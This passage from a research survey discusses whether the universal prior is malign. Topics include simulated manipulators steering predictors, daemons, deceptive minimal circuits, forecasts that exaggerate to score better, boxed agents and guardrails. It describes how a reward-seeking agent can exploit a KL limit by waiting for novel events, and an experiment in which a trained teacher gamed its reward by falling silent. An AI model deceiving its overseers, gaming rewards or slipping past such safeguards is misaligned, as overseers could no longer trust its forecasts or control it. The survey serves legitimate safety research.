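Manipulation therefore requires that steering a predictor take less computing power than running it. One commenter replied that this is common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same.

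A third commenter proposed a contest in which each player gets different measurements of a pyramid and must find its volume. A player who knows which measurements the others hold can work out who will find the exact volume and who will find only bounds on it. If all the players are good at geometry, this can be done with geometry alone, without simulating anyone's mind. The agents might reason in the same way about what any competent civilisation would do, although the commenter offered no proof that they could.

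nostalgebraist answered that an idealisation can be wrong about the main effect even when it leaves out something tiny. The boundary layer, a thin film of air next to an aeroplane's wing, occupies almost none of the surrounding space, but a model without it gets the forces on the wing wrong. In the malign prior argument, the omitted detail is that the agents only approximate the prior. Their approximation contains agents who use a cruder approximation, which contains agents who use a cruder one still, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. The commenter who had described the ten experts pointed out that chess programs face a similar regress, because each player reasons about the other's reasoning. They can still play well if they treat the moves at the deepest level as random.

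Reflective oracles could end the regress, since they let predictors that contain one another make exactly consistent predictions. But consistency may leave the agents with nothing useful to send. If they always act against the forecast, they send random noise, like the liar program, and if they always conform to it, many messages are consistent, as with the self-fulfilling program. A defender of the argument replied that consistency can still convey a lot, because if only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent, a reader who knows which two has 99 bits of information about the message. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model in which the manipulation succeeds or fails.

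In an earlier exchange, Christiano had conceded something close to nostalgebraist's point. He said that exact simulations of history might predict much better than rough ones but take too much computation for the agents to run. In that case, the true universal prior, updated on real data, could be benign. He did not think this would protect people who can only reason about the prior, because they could not tell an exact simulation from a good imitation any better than the agents could. The amount of computation required is therefore a stronger objection to claims about the exact prior than to claims about a limited system that tries to guess what the exact prior implies.

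nostalgebraist also doubts that the agents would want to do this. If everyone lives in some computable universe and uses the universal prior to work out which one, the manipulators are potential victims as well. Civilisations that reason alike will choose alike, so each one that decides to deceive others is in effect deciding that others will deceive it. All of them would do better if none tried. A commenter replied that the victims might simply be more naive than the manipulators, but agreed that there is probably little manipulation. In the commenter's view, this is because capable designers would see the danger and avoid using the prior unfiltered. nostalgebraist thinks they might be able to use it safely, since nobody would have a reason to corrupt it.

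### A sceptic partly persuaded

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument on the grounds that Solomonoff induction reasons correctly. On that view, if a correct reasoner concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then people should believe this too, and there has been no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes giving up this view after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth changed position because the universal prior does not assume that its data reach a predictor, an omission that the anthropic update exploits.

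Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design. Someone who believes that minds are separate from matter might be amazed to exist as a thinking being instead of a rock, conclude that a thinking creator wanted beings like them, and then try to do what the creator wants. Both the amazement and the conclusion come from a poor starting assumption. A Solomonoff predictor would be similarly surprised to find its data coming from a sensor on a robot, and the surprise could lead it to assign more probability to hypotheses in which somebody arranged it.

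Wyeth still thinks the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, because the argument depends on many conditions. Besides needing a simple universe, the manipulators have to evolve fairly early in its history, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. They need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, a desire Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators whom they cannot predict exactly. The users' universe must be computable, and the users' predictor must be able to reason about the manipulators.

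Wyeth adds that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. If manipulators act only at pivotal moments, and those moments have short descriptions, there cannot be many of them. For example, fewer than about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. These moments become rarer as history lengthens, and each one that passes normally is evidence against interference. However, the learning could take many years, and one successful intervention might be enough. Wyeth judges that the conditions for manipulation are unlikely to all hold at once, but a single simple universe that met them all could prove this wrong.

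### The same worry without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi argues that the manipulation argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the outcome ten years later, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better.

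Simulating an Oracle at a pivotal moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one, and the Oracle concludes that it is probably simulated. One plausible motive for running such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. If the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than humanity's, the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would then show a simulated Oracle an approving President if it recommends surrender and a disapproving one if it recommends war. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President is more likely to approve of surrender, and the real humans give up their territory.

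Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. First, the Oracle may be much more confident than the humans that it is simulated, because the simulations that need the least computation contain only an Oracle. A farmer who loses his home under the treaty can fairly doubt that anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to mislead an Oracle. The more serious mistake was to ask for a probability at all. Suppose there are 999 simulated Oracles for each real one, and the real decision controls a million times more resources than each simulated one. The Oracle is right to think there is a 99.9% chance that it is simulated. But the real decision controls about 99.9% of the resources at stake, so people who care about results should act almost as if they were certain to be in the real world.

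The universal prior becomes relevant when the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, so they cannot be compared by counting. One alternative is to weight each Oracle by how simply its universe and its location there can be described, which Matolcsi takes Solomonoff induction to do. The manipulators then don't need many simulations, because a single simulation in a place with a very short description can outweigh the real world.

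Wyeth and Matolcsi diagnose the problem differently, and their diagnoses call for different repairs. If Wyeth is right that the universal prior omits something, a better prior could fix it. In Matolcsi's story, the Oracle's answer is bad advice even though its probabilities may be entirely reasonable. That story depends on the Oracle being able to guess what simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's essay doubts that anyone could, because the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is compatible with simulators who want anything. Wyeth thinks their values might be regular enough to push forecasts in a common direction. Matolcsi suggests one, which is that all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI system that works out what simulators value and serves it. Even so, he thinks the problem probably won't matter in practice, at least for some time.

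### The rocket and the hash function

An ideal agent might be safe from daemons, which are agents with their own goals that arise inside another system's reasoning, if it knew everything they knew. Jessica Taylor examines this possibility in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* In Taylor's example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots loyal to them. Taylor finds it odd that the agent should do better by simulating the aliens than by thinking about rockets directly.

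Her formal model uses a hash function, which scrambles strings so that the only practical way to find an input with a particular kind of output is trial and error. A rocket design is a string of bits. The rocket reaches Neptune if the design's hash begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the design's first bit is 1. The simulated civilisation starts with two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous, while the agent starts with none. The agent prefers a loyal rocket but cares more about whether it works.

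The civilisation sends only the treacherous design. The agent can instantly check the hash and see that the rocket will work. It can also see the first bit, so it is not deceived. But finding another working design would take about $2^{100}$ attempts, or some 40,000 years at a billion billion attempts a second, so it builds the treacherous one.

The result depends on the agent not knowing about the loyal design, although the civilisation that knows about it exists only in the agent's own calculations. An agent that learned every fact its calculations produced would know both designs and could ignore the message. Taylor therefore suspects that a properly idealised agent would have no daemon problem. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computation but is not ideal in this sense, because it adjusts its weights using only the bits that programs output and ignores their intermediate results.

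The protection is less secure for reasoners with limited computation. Extracting what a simulated agent knows could be very hard, and simulating an agent with different goals might be the most efficient way to learn certain facts. Taylor notes that this would count against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, already have a version of the problem, because the traders they contain can reach results before the inductor does.

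A commenter gives the example of an exact method that takes $2^n$ steps and a poorly understood shortcut that takes $n^2$ steps and has a small, unknown bias. When $n$ is 60, the exact method takes about a billion billion steps and the shortcut takes 3,600. The reasoner can hardly avoid using the shortcut, but may be wise to treat it as a hostile agent. Finding out exactly what information the shortcut contains might take as long as running the exact method.

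Taylor later concluded that the most efficient agents probably would contain daemons and would have to use resources to defend against them, much as animals do against cancer. This overhead can multiply if agents are nested inside one another. If each of ten nested levels uses 10% more resources for security, total resource use rises by a factor of about 2.6.

### Four attempts at a repair

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor tries to fix the predictor itself. Her first idea is to build in the anthropic update by conditioning the predictor on its data going to a predictor like itself. Its hypotheses would then be about where in the universe such a predictor might be, and simulated agents would lose their advantage over the direct hypothesis.

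But alien civilisations could fool this version with decoys. They could guess the users' sensor record, build many predictors of the same kind, and feed each one that record followed by a message of their choice. If there were a million decoys for every genuine predictor with that record, the genuine one would get about a millionth of the weight, and the forecast would be the aliens' message.

One response is to find a way to recognise and exclude simulated people. The aliens could then build physical copies of the Earth instead, as in Wei Dai's version of the argument. Taylor calls these copies zoos, and no test for simulation would exclude them.

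A genuine Earth still differs from a zoo in how much of the universe its decisions affect, so the predictor could weight each location by its importance. This is close to what Matolcsi's diagnosis recommends. But the designers would have to specify what makes a region important before the predictor had learned anything about the universe. If their measure of importance overvalued some worthless region of space, the aliens could give their zoos control of that region and regain the weight the zoos had lost. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

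A commenter suggested that an agent with the right goals would do this weighting without being told to, because it would care most about the cases where its actions matter most. However, the agent would have to learn those goals, perhaps by watching a person, and aliens who could corrupt its predictions about that person could also corrupt the goals. As an alternative, the commenter proposed that the agent's own source code count for little in measuring complexity, so that the correct hypothesis could compete with the malicious ones. The agent would then give little weight to times when its leading hypotheses disagree about what the person will do. Taylor thought this second step was a decent approach if people are content for the agent to learn only intermediate goals, such as gaining useful resources, and to build on these in stages.

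### Penalising computation

Taylor's remaining idea is to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Predicting one person in a room should not require a galaxy of aliens. The standard way to express this preference is the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defines it as

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-(i+\ell(p))},$$

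where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the inner sum covers the programs that take $2^{\,i-\ell(p)}$ steps to output $x$. A program of length $\ell$ that takes $t$ steps therefore contributes $2^{-2\ell}/t$. Doubling its running time halves its weight, and each extra bit of length divides the weight by four.

In the invented example from the previous section, the manipulated program was 20 bits shorter than the direct one. Under the speed prior, this multiplies its relative weight by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, but the advantage disappears if it takes more than a trillion times as many steps. It could easily take that many if it simulated a galaxy of zoos while the direct program modelled only the room.

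Taylor does not expect a time penalty to work, because a hypothesis need not simulate the zoos. A short, fast program could reason abstractly about how likely the Earth is to be in a zoo and what the zoo's owners would want, much as people reading about the argument do. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them, and why it would outweigh a hypothesis with no aliens, but the discussion contains no reply. Taylor's objection shows that a time penalty does not exclude manipulated hypotheses, but it does not show that they would dominate.

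A time limit also removes honest hypotheses. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter favours a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and that keeps a similar bound on total error relative to those programs. Another commenter objects that simulating our universe takes so long that the limit would usually exclude the true physics. The search might then settle on a program that is itself a more efficient learner, with its own prior and perhaps its own goals. The first commenter replies that scientists also predict with approximations and rarely simulate the underlying physics.

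A much harsher penalty might succeed. Christiano suggested to Taylor that neural networks are probably benign if they use each weight in only one place. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a long chain of reasoning about aliens would require a very large number of them. But most practical networks share weights. Taylor thinks convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across a whole image, would have the original problem if they were large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life.

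### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano turned the hope behind these penalties into a mathematical problem in 2018. *Open question* asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures the total computation. Christiano thought the question had little practical importance in itself, since almost all real learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped answering it would produce ideas for harder cases.

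He suspected that the smallest circuit would not contain a daemon. A daemon that predicts well for its own purposes has to work out whether predicting well serves them. A circuit with "yes" built in as the answer would not need this reasoning, so it would be smaller, and it could never switch to "no".

Turning this into a proof is difficult. The obvious method would show how to remove the unnecessary reasoning from a circuit with a daemon, but the daemon's reasoning could be cryptographically scrambled together with the useful work so that no efficient procedure could separate them. "Daemon" also has no exact definition. One commenter considered a circuit that has to predict, to a certain accuracy, an agent whose behaviour includes random mistakes. The smallest circuit would leave out the mistakes, and so would pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does.

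In 2019 Evan Hubinger gave a conditional argument for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He assumes that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks, such as classifying images from different sets of examples, works by training a model for each task and then running it. He also assumes that on one of the tasks the circuit finds a deceptive model, one that behaves well while it is being selected and harmfully afterwards. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task in which each original task is a possible starting point. Solving the large task imposes exactly the same requirements as solving the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest circuit for the large task therefore behaves deceptively.

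This can happen because the pressure for a small circuit applies to the whole process of searching for a model and running it, and the fastest search won't necessarily find the model that runs fastest. A quick search may well be biased towards simple models, which are the ones Christiano warns about in his original argument.

A commenter doubted the assumption that the smallest circuit would learn anything, since a circuit with the right answers built in could skip the training. Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers grows with the number of tasks, whereas a learning procedure does not, so with enough tasks the circuit that learns is smaller. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected well-chosen direct rules to need a smaller circuit than learning.

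Another commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception or search, so it would work for any feature a circuit might have. It shows only that the question about a set of tasks is equivalent to the question about a single task. The case for deception therefore rests on the informal claim that the smallest circuits would sometimes learn badly.

A later commenter on Christiano's question accepted Hubinger's argument as "a reasonably convincing negative answer", but asked whether favouring small circuits only passes on deception from an unsafe search inside the circuit and never creates it. If so, people who understood why the outer search was safe could give more credit to forecasts from models that a similar search had found. Training would then encourage the system to use the safer method internally. It is unclear whether this precaution could carry over from each search to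 the next, but the commenter thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's example should not end work on penalties for computation.

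## Safety guarantees built on an ideal predictor

Some researchers design a whole system around an ideal predictor and try to prove that the system is safe, instead of repairing the universal prior. Much of this work comes from Michael Cohen, who debated output channels with Christiano, and from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Any such proof has to address the fact that a published forecast can change the event it is about, so a predictor may be able to improve its score by making the world more predictable. This danger exists even if there are no manipulators inside the predictor.

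### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true probabilities. Log loss is an example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that such rules can stop rewarding honesty once forecasts affect outcomes. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes the probability $p$, the chance of a run becomes

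$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is honest in this setting if it is still correct after publication, that is, if $f(p) = p$. Three forecasts meet this condition. The last row of the table shows the forecast with the lowest expected log loss.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
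| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

An AI that minimises log loss would publish 97%, which slightly overstates the risk and very probably causes a run. If it published 10%, the bank would probably survive.

Exaggeration pays because of how the costs and gains grow. Near an honest forecast, the cost of a small exaggeration grows with its square, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if $f$ is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also bound the error:

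$$\lVert p - f(p)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_f$ measures how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, $L_G$ measures how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score can change with its forecast, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the scoring rule penalises errors. For events with two outcomes, a designer who can limit $L_f$ can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make this bound arbitrarily small. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

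Another approach does not reward the predictor for influencing the outcome. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly resets its forecast to the frequency of runs that the last forecast produced. A forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. Both final forecasts match the frequency of runs they produce, like the consistent answers of a self-fulfilling program, but the second usually leads to a bank run. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors instead. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by bringing it about.

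### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

An agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does, has a stronger reason to influence the world, because it could take control of its own reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that would gain nothing by doing this. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types back replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward, which is already fixed when the door opens and its actions can first affect anything outside the room.

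BoMAI learns a model of its environment and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so the mentor has less and less to teach it. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses, BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor.

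However, the computer stores the rewards in its memory, where somebody could change them later. One model of the world might equate reward with what the operator types, and another with the number in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted perfectly. An agent that used the second model might persuade the operator to start an outside process that eventually changes the number.

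Cohen and colleagues exclude such models by penalising memory. During an episode, each model can use only $\ell$ memory cells, and its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Between episodes its memory is unlimited. A model can therefore save cells by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused in the same episode, and let $\hat\nu_i$ be the model that BoMAI uses in episode $i$. The theorem is

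$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\; P\big(\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu_i \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\big) = 1.$$

With a severe enough penalty, then, BoMAI will almost certainly come to use only benign models and never go back.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible because tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. The supporting evidence is thin, consisting of a comparison in which memory use rose with the size of the environment among agents with above-median scores on a public set of test environments. This does not show whether a harmful model of a particular room could save memory in some other way.

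A severe penalty also slows learning. If the true model needs a million cells and $\beta$ is 1/1,000, the penalty reduces its prior weight by about 10 million bits. BoMAI may need a lot of experience before it gives that model more weight than simpler ones that are wrong.

The theorem covers only the distant future, so BoMAI might do something disastrous first. Cohen and colleagues answer informally that it would learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also accept that BoMAI would learn to give convincing answers, which need not be correct. They suggest testing its proposals outside and asking it, in a later episode, for the best argument against a new proposal. This seems reasonable for mistakes that people can survive. But an agent indifferent to the outside world has no reason to avoid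 harming it, and its advice still reaches that world through the operator.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers have used a much more practical safeguard when training language models with rewards. They limit the KL divergence of the trained model's behaviour from that of a base model trained only to predict text. This limit discourages behaviour that is very unlikely under the base model and rules out behaviour to which the base model assigns zero probability.

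Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this safeguard can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has seen too little to be sure and assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the person pressing it. An agent that presses the button with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

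Their main theorem shows how far a reward-seeking agent can exploit this uncertainty. Let $\xi$ be a Solomonoff-style imitator, $U$ the agent's utility function and $x$ the history so far. Let $E$ be a kind of event that has just happened for the first time, and $v$ any value below the best the agent could achieve. Then some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ and satisfies, in bits,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big).$$

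The constant $d$ is small, and the last term is the complexity of a number required for the policy's search. A suitable choice of $v$ may keep that number simple. The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, so if the right-hand side were 60 bits and the agent took a million more actions, the divergence would average less than 0.0001 bits per action.

The proof takes each hypothesis about the trusted people and adds a twin that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then maximises utility. The extra instructions are short, so the twin's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side of the bound. Since $E$ has never occurred before, both fit the data equally well. The twins therefore keep at least that fraction of the original weight, and an agent that behaves as they do diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits. The proof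 requires only that the imitator does not rule out any simple behaviour, and it does not assume that the hypotheses contain scheming agents.

More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could wait for such an event, like the first day of a new decade, and then change its behaviour. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between two distributions, would be worse. Under that limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

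The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier arguments about reward tampering. A more obvious objection is that nobody trains Solomonoff imitators. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that reason increasingly carefully. They also tested whether a real language model had the same weakness.

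### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. One copy played a student in a conversation, and the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. The agent's total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and always doing something to which the base model gives a probability of one in 22,000 produces a KL divergence of 10 nats.

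With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of the nats at the start, because once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model assigned a higher probability to more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it changed in the same way but stayed silent less reliably.

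GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also rated the base model's conversations as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's 96% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent more often and the 10-nat agent about as often as before. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

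Probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had likely moved further from the human data than from the model of that data. This supports the argument's central step, that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. The result does not show that the best ways of earning reward are generally simple, and the agent was far too weak to try anything dangerous.

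### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

The same paper proposes a more cautious imitator, which Cohen had developed earlier with Hutter and Neel Nanda. After each observation, it ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it:

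$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid x) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}} \nu(a \mid x).$$

If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0, the imitator uses the lowest, 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

Let $\mu$ be the hypothesis that correctly describes the trusted person, with prior weight $w_\mu$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w_\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mu$ never leaves the top set. In that case $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any policy within a KL budget $b$ of $\nu_\alpha$ is also within $b$ of the person and never does anything the person would never do.

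This guarantee depends on setting $\alpha$ below a number that nobody knows. If the correct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify, $\alpha$ has to be less than about $2^{-1000}$, and the top set may contain a huge number of conflicting hypotheses. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but there could be very many before then. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no practical way to build such an imitator, and that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far the system can surpass people.

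Bengio and colleagues applied similar caution to forecasts of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025). *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on that paper, explains that, with high probability, the true chance of harm at every time step is no greater than the highest chance given by any theory in a finite set of leading ones. A guardrail can therefore reject an action if any of those theories gives it too high a chance of harm. The commentary objects that the guarantee no longer holds if the true theory is not among the hypotheses. Checking this would require knowing that the system's model of the world is good enough to recognise harm, which is much of what people wanted the guarantee to establish.

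### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) drop the reward-seeking agent and make a safety case for only the predictor, the core of the Scientist AI proposal. They ask whether training could produce a predictor that pursues a hidden goal by misreporting risks.

They keep the assumption that a correct theory is among the hypotheses. They defend it by arguing that the hypotheses include causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific theory. This makes the assumption more plausible for the ideal predictor, but a real predictor could search only a small part of such a large class. The design avoids one difficulty from earlier sections because the causal models treat the predictor's published answers as external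 inputs. A theory of the world must therefore specify what each answer would cause, but need not compute which answer the predictor will give.

The training data first go through a process that separates facts from claims. A measurement or a proved theorem counts as a fact. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as the fact that the society published it, and the predictor must separately assign a probability to the sentence being true. This is meant to avoid the problem with the human simulator in the vault example by letting people ask what is true instead of what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues accept that it solves the problem only partly, since a network may contain information it never expresses in words. They specify what the process must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm.

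Let $D_n$ be the resulting fixed dataset. Training aims to make the predictor $Q$ match the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, which is the prior $P_0$ updated on $D_n$. $Q$ answers a query by estimating the probability $P_n(y\mid x)$ that the statement $y$ is true given $x$. The training loss $J(Q)$ is zero only if $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every query. Events after deployment cannot reward or penalise the predictor during that training run, although developers may add them to the data for a new run.

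Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison leaves out the bank run, because weather forecasts do not change the weather. Bengio and colleagues handle such cases outside the predictor. Write $\mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)$ for the act of publishing the answer $q$. Ordinary code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold, looks for an answer that satisfies

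$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)\big),$$

so that the predictor would still give the same answer after taking its publication into account. If several answers qualify, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank it could publish 10%. If no answer qualifies, it can publish one that comes close.

A guardrail then decides whether to release the answer. The designers specify a harmful event $H$, and the predictor estimates the probability of $H$ both with the answer released and with the system silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by $\alpha$ or more. For example, an answer that raises the probability of $H$ from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 would block it.

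### Consequence-invariance

A predictor can steer the world even when all its forecasts are accurate. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker repeatedly moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could pull the marker towards position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

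Consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition that excludes this kind of steering. Consider a shuffle $\sigma$ that matches each possible world with another. The shuffle must leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every query it can answer both before and after the shuffle,

$$Q(y\mid x) = Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x).$$

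The predictor must not treat two futures differently if the prior and the past give no reason to. The ideal posterior $P_n$ has this property because shuffling the futures changes neither the dataset, which lies in the past, nor the prior probabilities in Bayes' rule.

For the marker, one shuffle swaps left and right, so the forecast probability of a step to the right at position $z$ must equal one minus the forecast probability of a step to the right at position $-z$. The table compares three predictors, with the marker starting at 0.

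| Predictor | Forecast at −5 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 5 | Satisfies the mirror condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steers towards 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in the protection: position 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out steering towards it. In a variant where the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, the symmetry covers every position and rules out every target. The protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives a harmful outcome has, and on whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Outcomes such as a loss of human control may have no obvious mirror image.

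A half-trained predictor will almost certainly violate the condition by making lopsided errors. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike. This rules out selecting predictors for the effects of their answers, but training could still favour a dangerous predictor by chance.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem concerns these accidents. Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Group all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then at every step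 $t$ of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \;\le\; C\,R.$$

The bound holds because, within any band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C$ times the fraction before, which is at most $R$. The average over the bands is therefore also at most $CR$. For example, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a billion.

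The guarantee therefore depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The argument for a small $C$ is that training never uses feedback on the consequences of answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate harmless ones. The theorem also requires that training does not greatly favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether any information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. If so, training might favour those networks.

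The argument about $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The example is a predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 users, sending each one 100 critical messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If it misjudged each one independently with probability 1/100, it would misjudge them all with probability $10^{-20000}$.

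The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors may be far from independent. A single flaw, such as a failure to recognise slow emotional harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had that flaw, $R$ would be at least 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a flaw would usually conflict with other requirements on the predictor, such as answering paraphrased questions consistently, and would raise its training loss. They also require training to include a substantial share of questions about harm. These are reasons to expect fewer such flaws, but they do not support a figure near $10^{-20000}$.

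An appendix replaces the product with a more detailed bound for a single band $B$:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \;\le\; \exp\big(K_t + K_0 + \log N - d\,\Psi\big).$$

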